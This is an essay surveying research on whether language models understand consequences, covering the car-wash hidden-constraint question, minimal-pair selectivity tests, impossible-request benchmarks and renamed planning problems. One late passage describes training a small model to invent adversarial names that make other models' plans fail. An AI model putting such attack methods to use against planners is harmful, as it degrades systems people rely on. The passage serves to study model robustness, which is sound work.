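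An imperfect agent is unlikely to meet the original condition at every depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a suboptimal agent that chooses actions from the current state alone can't stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals get deeper without limit. Intuitively, small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 100 independent steps does only 37% as well as possible over all of them.

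Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these lay at transitions that had passed the test. When the researchers put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. The method needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference, so it suits simulators better than real environments such as homes. Testing transitions separately does fit the uneven performance of real systems, which may know much more about some objects, such as cups, than about others, such as glue.

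Poor performance doesn't prove that an agent lacks knowledge. Lu and colleagues make no claim about what an agent knows where it fails, since it may have a good model and plan badly with it. They also prove that an observer can invent a different world in which the failing agent's behaviour would count as competent.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues also does not fully address novel situations, because it considers new goals in a world whose transition probabilities stay the same. Gluing down the cup changes what a tug does, so unless the state already included the glue, the agent is now in a different world. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents that adapt to such changes, and Richens and colleagues conclude that these agents need strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what within the state. An agent could pass every bet about the ordinary stack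 without this extra knowledge. Success in unfamiliar games is more relevant to novel situations, because the player has to find out how the new world works.

### The lookup table

If an agent meets all the conditions, the theorem implies that its policy contains a world model, in the sense that an observer can compute one from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that this doesn't show how the agent uses the model, for example whether it plans with it. The information could be spread over thousands of separate responses and never be combined inside the agent.

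In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers writes down every one in which one party's replies are sensible and stores them on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far, until the hour is up.

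The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block extends the idea to action. If sense organs have limited precision, a robot can receive only a finite number of sequences of sensations in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each. That robot would lift the cup off the books whenever a sensible person would.

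Block's table covers every case that can arise within the time limit, so it avoids Millière and Rathkopf's objection that a table of memorized sums fails on any sum it doesn't contain. Richens's theorem doesn't rule out the table either. If the robot did well enough on the bets, an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its choices. So either a toaster-like machine understands consequences or, as seems much more plausible, the theorem's conclusion falls short of understanding. On both Sutton's view of language models and Block's view of the machine, the knowledge belongs to the people who supplied the words.

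The usual objection is that nobody could build the table. Block discusses a rough estimate that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence simply is a capacity for sensible behaviour. That answer works against the claim, but someone asking about an actual language model can accept Block's point that inner workings matter and still conclude that the model isn't a complete table, because no computer could hold one.

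The same reasoning applies to Richens's small experimental world. By Cifuentes's count, that world has more than 10^600 goals of depth ten with just two alternatives each, but its transition probabilities fit in a list of 2,000 numbers. A physical agent that did well across all those goals would have to work out its choices from something far smaller than a list of those choices, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate.

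How much this reply supports the claim that the agent understands depends on which goals the agent has faced. The proof of the theorem needs only 25 bets for each of the 2,000 transitions, so a table with 50,000 rows could hold the right first move for each bet. Good performance on those bets would show that the agent had the information, but it would be weak evidence that the agent wasn't using a table. Good performance on goals drawn at random from a range too large for anyone to have listed the answers would be stronger evidence.

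Block suggested that a modest table combined with a bag of conversational tricks might do as well as most people in a test of conversation. The argument from size doesn't rule out such a hybrid, because it could fit in a computer. The hybrid should do well on familiar requests and on many new ones that resemble them, but fail when a small change to the facts reverses the right answer and none of its tricks accounts for the change.

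## Written questions with a hidden or changed condition

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question in which one easily overlooked fact reverses the obvious answer. The user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and the question is "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the user tried the question on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

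That requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that must hold for an action to achieve its goal. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) derives the answer in formal logic by working backwards from the goal that something washes this car. Only a car wash can do that, and an object has to be in the same place as whatever washes it. The car is where its owner is, so any workable plan has to move it. The derivation is short because someone has already written down the premise about location. A language model has to pick that premise out of everything the question leaves unsaid, which is a small instance of the qualification problem.

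### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model through Opper, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why. On a single try, 42 of the 53 chose "walk", typically explaining that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

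Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 33 never did, and the remaining 15 varied from run to run. The test came out within days of the original post, so the five are very unlikely to have learned the answer from the publicity.

Some correct answers came with irrelevant reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on its single try, reasoning that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them takes energy. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

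A common objection was that people would fail the question too, so Wunderlich had the polling platform Rapidata put the same two options to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% chose drive. The other 28.5% probably knew that a car can't be washed from 50 metres away but answered quickly, without thinking about the car. A wrong answer to a trick question is weak evidence of ignorance in a model as well, although a momentary lapse can't explain a model failing ten times out of ten.

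OpenAI's GPT-5 chose "drive" in seven of ten runs, which is similar to the human average. The two rates measure different things, because GPT-5's answer changed between runs, while each person answered only once. Most people might have answered correctly every time if asked repeatedly.

The question soon became too well known to be a good test. GPT-5.2 had failed all ten of Wunderlich's runs, but it chose driving in Opper's later six-model poll, *I want to wash my car*. In another Opper poll, a model supported its answer by naming models that "pass the test". When a third Opper poll used different wording, GPT-5.4 still recommended a healthy five-minute walk, while three other models said to take the car. These are single answers, so they are only weak evidence of what the models had learned.

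### The right answer for the wrong reason

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model that reliably answers "drive" may simply have learned that driving is the safe answer to walk-or-drive questions. Removing the need to bring the car tests this. If somebody only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a model that keeps track of where the car has to be should answer "walk", while a model with a habit of answering "drive" will do so again.

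Li and colleagues began by measuring how the answer changes with distance. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read off the exact probability of each answer. For each prompt they computed

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of walking by about 2.7. The researchers asked about a car wash and a coffee shop, each at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should affect the score for the coffee shop. For the car wash, a model that followed the constraint would score below zero at 10 metres and about the same at every other distance.

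No model did this. In all seven, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, and the constraint shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven preferred walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The constraint affected Qwen3-4B much more than GPT-OSS-120B, although accuracy alone would suggest the opposite. At 10 metres, Qwen3-4B's score for preferring walking to driving fell from 26.7 for coffee to 12.8 for the car wash, but the preference was so strong that it still answered "walk". GPT-OSS-120B's score fell only from 0.9 to −2.1, yet it chose "drive" for all six phrasings of the car-wash question because it had hardly preferred walking for coffee.

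The evidence is persuasive for the six models whose answer was to walk. It is less conclusive for GPT-OSS-120B, because a sensible adviser might also give some weight to distance. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 15% chance that the car is already at the car wash, and treats that case like a trip for coffee. With GPT-OSS-120B's preferences about coffee, this adviser would give walking a probability of about 11% at 10 metres, and less at longer distances. A score of −2.1 also corresponds to a probability of 11%.

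The method also makes the model answer before it has written any reasoning. Wunderlich required reasoning and put the car wash 50 metres away instead of 100, and GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" in only one of ten runs. The way the question is asked can evidently affect the result as much as the choice of model.

### Which constraints models miss

Li and colleagues assembled 500 prompts about shopping, travel, work, medicine and other everyday matters, and ran them on 14 models to find out how widespread such mistakes are. On average, the models were right 84.2% of the time on the 142 basic questions in which a hidden constraint applied. They did worst on presence constraints, which require some object to be at the destination, averaging 61.5%. Their averages on the other four kinds of constraint ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%.

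The models also did worse when the wrong answer was more tempting. For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, medium and weak lure, such as a car wash 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the lure weakened. This fits the distance curves, in which the constraint and the lure favour opposite answers.

The 500 prompts include versions without the constraint, on which average accuracy was only 73.9%. This suggests that some models were choosing the cautious answer by default. But the rewritten versions differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, so something other than the constraint may have changed the answers.

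### Minimal pairs and selectivity

A minimal pair is two test items that differ in one fact, which reverses the correct answer. Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the answer, because a person can carry a lamp.

Claude drafted the texts, and human raters decided which answers were right. Five raters judged each version, and no rater saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action for each version. Two more people compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The final test included 100 of the 141 candidate pairs.

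Ten models then answered each question seven times. Let p_A be how often a model picks the constrained action, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it picks that action when the constraint has gone. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always answers "walk" or guesses at random also scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

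Selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 picked the constrained action in 18% of the trials where nothing called for it, but an ordinary test, which counts only p_A, would give it a perfect score. Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models on p_A and fourth on selectivity.

The human raters scored 0.867. Nine models scored lower, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher, at 0.876. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in V4 Pro's score, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.92. However, the human score is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep. So the best model was about as selective as people on these questions, and possibly more so.

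The kinds of constraint differ much more in p_A than in p_R:

| What must hold | Example | Accuracy on the 500-prompt test | p_A on minimal pairs | p_R on minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
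| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Procedure | The shop must be open | 81.7% | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Models wrongly applied constraints of every kind, but the ones they overlooked were mostly about presence. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models said to drive only 46% of the time on average, even though the car has to be there. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 16 presence pairs, but models showed the same weakness in the larger test.

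The results for individual models bear on Sutton's claim that models need experience to learn consequences. On presence pairs where the constraint applied, GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action in 47% of its answers, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it every time. Language models have never walked to a car wash without the car they meant to wash, so if some still avoid that mistake, making it oneself can't be the only way to learn to avoid it. However, a general preference for cautious answers may explain part of their success.

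Selectivity counts both kinds of error equally, although one is worse for the person asking. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking to have the car washed wastes the whole trip. Leaning towards driving when in doubt may therefore be good advice, which is a fair defence of Opus 4.6 as an adviser but doesn't show whether its answer depended on the car.

### Impossible requests

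*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a test with 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work. For example, people plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill up an electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. The requests include prices, times and distances that can prompt the model to start calculating. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and decline to work out the plan.

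Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the items, and eight of the 12 models passed less than 30%. Pass rates were lower for requests that contained more numbers.

These rates don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the items for being hard. They tried each candidate item on one of four strong models and had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite it if it proved too easy for that model. They kept only items that had produced a failure. All four models were also among the 12 they later evaluated. Such a test is still good for studying how models fail.

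The scoring is also strict, because a reply fails if it mentions the problem but still does the calculation. The clearest failures are the replies that raised no objection at all, which made up 31.1% of Opus 4.7's replies and 32.4% of GPT-5.5's.

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether the models lacked the relevant common sense or had it but didn't use it. They took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked those models about the impossibility without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new replies passed. The researchers conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models already had.

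That is believable for these cases, where the models had already mentioned the problem. But Wu and colleagues did not go back to the replies that raised no objection, where real ignorance was much more likely. Jo's study of the car-wash question is a little more informative. Without a special prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "walk" in all 20 trials. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but Sonnet 4.5 could evidently use the missing fact once Jo pointed to it.

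### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If models have the knowledge, better instructions might get them to use it. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before making a recommendation, its score on the car-wash question rose from 0% to 85%. Telling the model about the user instead, including where the car was parked, raised the score to only 30%. With the structured prompt, the model had described the task as being about the car in all 17 correct answers and mainly about the person in the three wrong ones. Apparently the model did better when it wrote down the goal before choosing.

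The order of reasoning and answer seems to matter. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right in all 100 trials with the same short prompt. Jo then placed the same four steps inside the instructions of a commercial interview-coaching product, which ran to more than 60 lines and told the model to lead with specifics. Scores fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

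Neither study included a trip that didn't require the car, so a prompt that made Claude always recommend driving would also have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues found that three kinds of warning raised scores on SaliTrap. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a prompt that made a model suspicious of all plans could have produced the same gain.

Li and colleagues ran the comparison that these studies lack, testing three prompts on their minimal pairs with four models. The prompts asked the models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model, only one produced a statistically reliable gain, raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04 when it was asked to break the goal into steps. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly less selective, because it raised p_R by 0.05 and left p_A almost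 unchanged.

A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing. DeepSeek R1's p_A barely changed, but its p_R rose by 0.31 and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to 0.53. The model had started treating the constraint as if it always applied. This harm would not have shown up in a test made up only of car-wash questions.

The grader can introduce the same bias. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark some of the answers and gave it a description of the constraint each scenario was about. When the constraint had been removed from the scenario, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the description, it made no mistakes.

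Li and colleagues say that the apparent gains from prompting largely vanish under paired scoring, but one of their own results complicates this. On the 500-prompt test, listing conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. The model improved both with and without the constraint, which excess caution can't explain. The larger test also used free-form answers, while the pairs offered two options, and the researchers say they can't attribute the disagreement between the tests to any one difference. Llama 4 Scout shows more clearly that an overall gain can hide a decline. Its overall score on the 500-prompt test rose by 6.6 points, even though its score on the questions where the constraint applied fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

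### Rules that change in plain sight

Before the car wash question, researchers mostly tested changed conditions by telling the model about them. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules, which it calls counterfactual tasks. MIT's article about the study for general readers, *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated*, gives arithmetic and chess as examples. In everyday arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine, where "10" means nine, it is 100.

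The models did much worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether the models had understood the new rules, so misread instructions don't explain most of its drop in performance. The study concluded that the models' skills depended partly on the conditions they had seen in training.

A drop in score alone doesn't show that a model has only memorized answers. Most people who understand addition are also slower and less accurate in base nine, because they have never practised it. The above-chance scores suggest that the models had some general ability but also relied a good deal on habit.

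Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically remove the habit. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained this way. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary questions but 41.2% when a premise contradicted what it had learned. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Much larger models may behave differently.

The car-wash question is hard because it doesn't state that the car's location matters. Counterfactual tasks don't have this difficulty, since they state the new rule and the model only has to apply it.

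### Results from autumn 2026

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested much newer models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one version can be solved and the other has a single changed value or assumption that makes it impossible. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 millimetres, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 millimetres downward. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed, though a reply could end with either "solved" or "cannot solve".

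OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible versions, and nearly all the models rarely rejected a valid one. A program generated the numbers, and spotting the contradiction generally requires working out what the structure would do, so memory of similar problems would be little help. For these three models, this is much better evidence that they can predict consequences than any number of correct answers about car washes. But Sutton could reply that textbooks supply the laws of mechanics, and that following them is the kind of computation he already allows.

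Models that solved more of the valid problems weren't always better at rejecting the flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16. But Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible versions, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

Three other recent Claude models missed 12 of their 90 chances to reject a flawed problem. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version, and reported the original as "solved". A program reading only the status would miss the correction, which an engineer would see in the full reply.

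The results were also unstable. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a round of tests that began about a day later. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed. Alongside that last run, they tried an answer form that offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect. With this form, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems and solved all 30 valid ones. If rejection is treated as the constrained action, its selectivity was 0.40 with the original form and 1.00 with the new one.

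So some prompt changes still improve results under paired scoring. This one may have worked partly because it gave the model a natural way to report a flaw it had already detected. However, it had drawbacks for other models. With the new form, Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from nine, but it solved 19 valid ones, down from 24.

Hidden constraints in people's lives are harder to score. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 messages for *HearsayBench* from people whose circumstances rule out the usual advice, such as a doctoral student in the United States who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. All 15 models scored lower for giving advice the person could follow than for inferring the person's situation, by an average of 24%. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest drop, from 4.41 to 4.17 on five-point scales, but the two scales measure different things,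 so a difference that small may mean nothing. The test also has no versions of the messages in which the usual advice would work, so a model that always assumed it wouldn't work might do well.

Even the newest models score much lower when they have to find the constraints themselves. *FDE-Gym* (2026) tests models on projects for a sponsor and compares projects whose constraints are stated with projects whose constraints the model has to discover. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.82 when the constraints were stated and 0.62 when it had to discover them, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.73 and 0.39. A model can recall that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but it presumably has to look for a particular client's requirements.

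None of these three tests repeats the everyday minimal pairs on the autumn models, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5 would still recommend walking across the street for new tyres.

### What a pair of answers leaves open

If a model answers "drive" for the couch and "walk" for the lamp, its answer depends on what the person is carrying. Correct answers about couches alone couldn't show that. But the two answers don't show how the model got from the object to the answer. It may have worked out whether a person could carry each object, or it may merely associate couches with vans.

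More variants can help distinguish a model that relies on associations from one that uses weight and size, because the first should get more of them wrong. For example, a deflated inflatable couch fits in a bag, but a street lamp doesn't. A lookup table like Block's could also cover such variants, though hardly as many as a program can generate.

Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle the matter. Sonar wrote the same essay for driving and for walking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended leaving the car at home, then explained why the car was needed. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claims to behaviour. They suggest using minimal pairs to study a model's internal activity, since two prompts that differ in one fact make it easier to find where the model represents that fact and whether its answer depends on it.

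Failing a pair is also ambiguous. A model that answers "walk" to the car wash question may lack the knowledge that the car has to be there, or it may have answered before using that knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's quick corrections suggest that the second explanation was usually right, at least for the car wash.

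## Planning problems with renamed actions

Unlike a car-wash question, which leaves out the decisive condition, a classical planning problem states every condition, so solving it requires no common sense. Researchers can therefore replace all the familiar words with unrelated ones and check whether a model still finds a plan.

### A three-block example

Each action in a planning problem has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same, as McCarthy and Hayes proposed. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand moves blocks one at a time. A block is "clear" if it has nothing on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

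| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty |
| Put down x | Hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds x |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty |
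| Stack x on y | Hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds x; y is clear |

Suppose the blue block is on the yellow one, the yellow and red blocks are on the table, and the goal is to have yellow on red. The hand can't pick up yellow yet, because yellow isn't clear. This plan works:

1. Unstack blue from yellow. The hand now holds blue, and yellow is clear.
2. Put down blue. The hand is empty again.
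3. Pick up yellow.
4. Stack yellow on red.

Without step 2 the plan fails, because picking up yellow requires an empty hand.

A version called Mystery Blocksworld renames the four actions in the table "attack", "succumb", "feast" and "overcome". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a held block is in "pain". A block on top of another "craves" it. If blue, yellow and red become objects a, b and c, the goal is for b to crave c. The plan is to feast a from b, succumb a, attack b, and overcome b from c. Attacking b requires harmony, which feasting a removes and succumbing a restores.

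Renaming the actions doesn't change the logic of the problem, so a program that works only from the stated effects does equally well on the original and renamed versions. A model that relies on what people usually write about blocks should do worse on the renamed version.

### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced both versions as a test for language models. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks, but only 4.3% of the Mystery versions and 2% when random strings replaced the names. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 probably solved the ordinary problems by pattern matching.

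Later experiments supported this conclusion. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested a language model trained to write plans. The model solved none of the renamed Blocksworld problems and tended to write the original action names instead of the ones in the prompt. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the translation from Mystery terms back into blocks. GPT-4 still scored only 10%, although translating first and then planning should have brought its score close to the one it got on ordinary Blocksworld.

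The same study tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery versions and 37.3% of a new random-string version. The model couldn't have memorized plans for the random-string version because the strings were new, whereas Mystery Blocksworld had been public for two years. It must therefore have used the stated effects at least some of the time.

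o1-preview was still far from reliable. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger ordinary problems requiring at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues made the goal impossible, it recognized this in 27% of cases and wrote a full plan in 54%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 standard problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second each. Renaming also lowered o1-preview's score on problems that didn't involve blocks. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), it solved 94% of problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, and 52% after renaming.

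### Frontier models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, and they later extended it to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt and no tools, while the state-of-the-art planners had 30 minutes per task. A separate program checked every plan. In the renamed versions, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

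| Solver | Ordinary tasks solved | Renamed tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The planner LAMA is the usual baseline in such studies, and Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more ordinary tasks than either planner, and it still beat LAMA after renaming. However, the planners need far less computation and typically finish within seconds on one processor.

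Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognized four of the eight renamed domains, including Blocksworld, and never recognized the other four. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had succeeded mainly by recognizing domains and recalling known strategies, renaming should have hurt it more in the domains it didn't recognize.

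This is strong evidence that a language model can work out the consequences of actions from a description alone, since no other text describes what these random strings do. It doesn't show that the model could predict the effects of a real action that nobody had described.

### Long puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

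- Tower of Hanoi: the player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: red and blue checkers in a row have to swap places.
- River Crossing: pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- Blocks World: the player rearranges stacks, as in the example above.

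The accuracy of every reasoning model tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, fell to zero once the problems passed a certain size. As the problems approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help.

A small error rate per move could account for much of the collapse. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. It would fail the larger puzzles despite knowing very well what a move does. But a steady error rate doesn't explain why the models reasoned less about harder puzzles.

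*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued instead that the test format was at fault, because the models had to write out every move. A fifteen-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves about two tokens per move, which is too few. When asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models wrote one with very high accuracy. This shows they knew the method, though they could have remembered it, since the program is a standard textbook exercise.

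Another objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three people, so a model can't be blamed for failing to get them across.

Later experiments clearly supported the objection about River Crossing. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved versions with more than 100 pairs once it was tested only on solvable puzzles. The evidence for the output-limit explanation was weaker. In the same study, the model ran into trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when allowed to work in stages. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no cut-off answers, and letting a model make one move at a time and see the new position didn't delay the collapse. So output limits explain failures on the largest towers, but not why failures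 begin at much smaller ones.

Newer models can produce much longer solutions. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. The 2025 collapse therefore did not reflect a permanent limit on the length of correct plans language models can write.

### Asking what an action does

A plan can fail because of a wrong prediction or a bad choice, and direct questions help tell these apart. *ACPBench* (2024), for example, asks whether a ferry will be empty after a car boards it, and whether a particular car can leave the ferry now. Some questions in *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) give a sequence of actions and ask for the first impossible one.

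PlanBench also includes a test of this kind, in which GPT-4 gave the correct state after a sequence of actions in 31.8% of cases, slightly less often than it produced a valid plan. It often failed to predict the result of a given plan, so its difficulty was not only in searching for one.

Newer models do much better. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games in a logical notation. An answer was fully correct only if it contained every right fact or move and no wrong ones.

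| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Give the state after one stated move | 95.6% | 31.3% |
| List every move now allowed | 83.9% | 14.1% |
| Give the state after five stated moves | 73.4% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the final state | 65.3% | 9.6% |

If Gemini 2.5 Pro made independent errors on 4.4% of moves, it would get five in a row right about 80% of the time, not far above its actual 73.4%. So it usually predicted the effect of a single move correctly, and much of its lower accuracy on longer sequences probably came from occasional errors accumulating. These tasks had no goal, whereas planning also requires finding moves that reach one. A low planning score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't predict what individual actions do.

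Some errors came from sensible assumptions. In this notation, a fact disappears after every move unless a rule preserves it, which is the opposite of the default in Blocksworld. A farming game was missing two such rules, apparently by mistake, so a player who bought or grew one product lost the others. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. But when predicting the next state, it behaved as if the missing rules were there. A real farmer would keep the other products, but the task was to follow the rules as written.

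### Why renaming lowers scores

Renaming may hurt a model's performance because the model depends on familiar words, because strange names are harder to keep track of, or because the original names helped it retrieve useful knowledge. For example, a model that recognizes Blocksworld may use the known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the stacks.

Świechowski and colleagues compared three kinds of renaming on the five-move task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings, 58.3% with numbered placeholders such as "term1", and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. All three remove the same useful knowledge, so its loss can't explain the differences between them. Dictionary words probably lowered the score most because their usual meanings interfered. Numbered placeholders look alike and are easy to mix up, which suggests that memory load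 matters too.

Misleading names can lower a model's success rate far more than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that would make other models' plans fail. In a task about walking to a particular object, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 97% of the time with ordinary names, 94% with random English words and 29% with the invented names. These names are close to a worst case, so we can infer little from the 29% about how well R1 would handle ordinary unfamiliar names.

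Obadinma and Zhu then asked R1 to work out what the names meant. It recovered most of the meanings and planned well using its own translation. R1 therefore had the knowledge it needed but hadn't used it while planning, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could explain why the car had to be at the car wash once Jo asked. GPT-4 had a more basic problem, since its planning improved little even when researchers gave it the translation.

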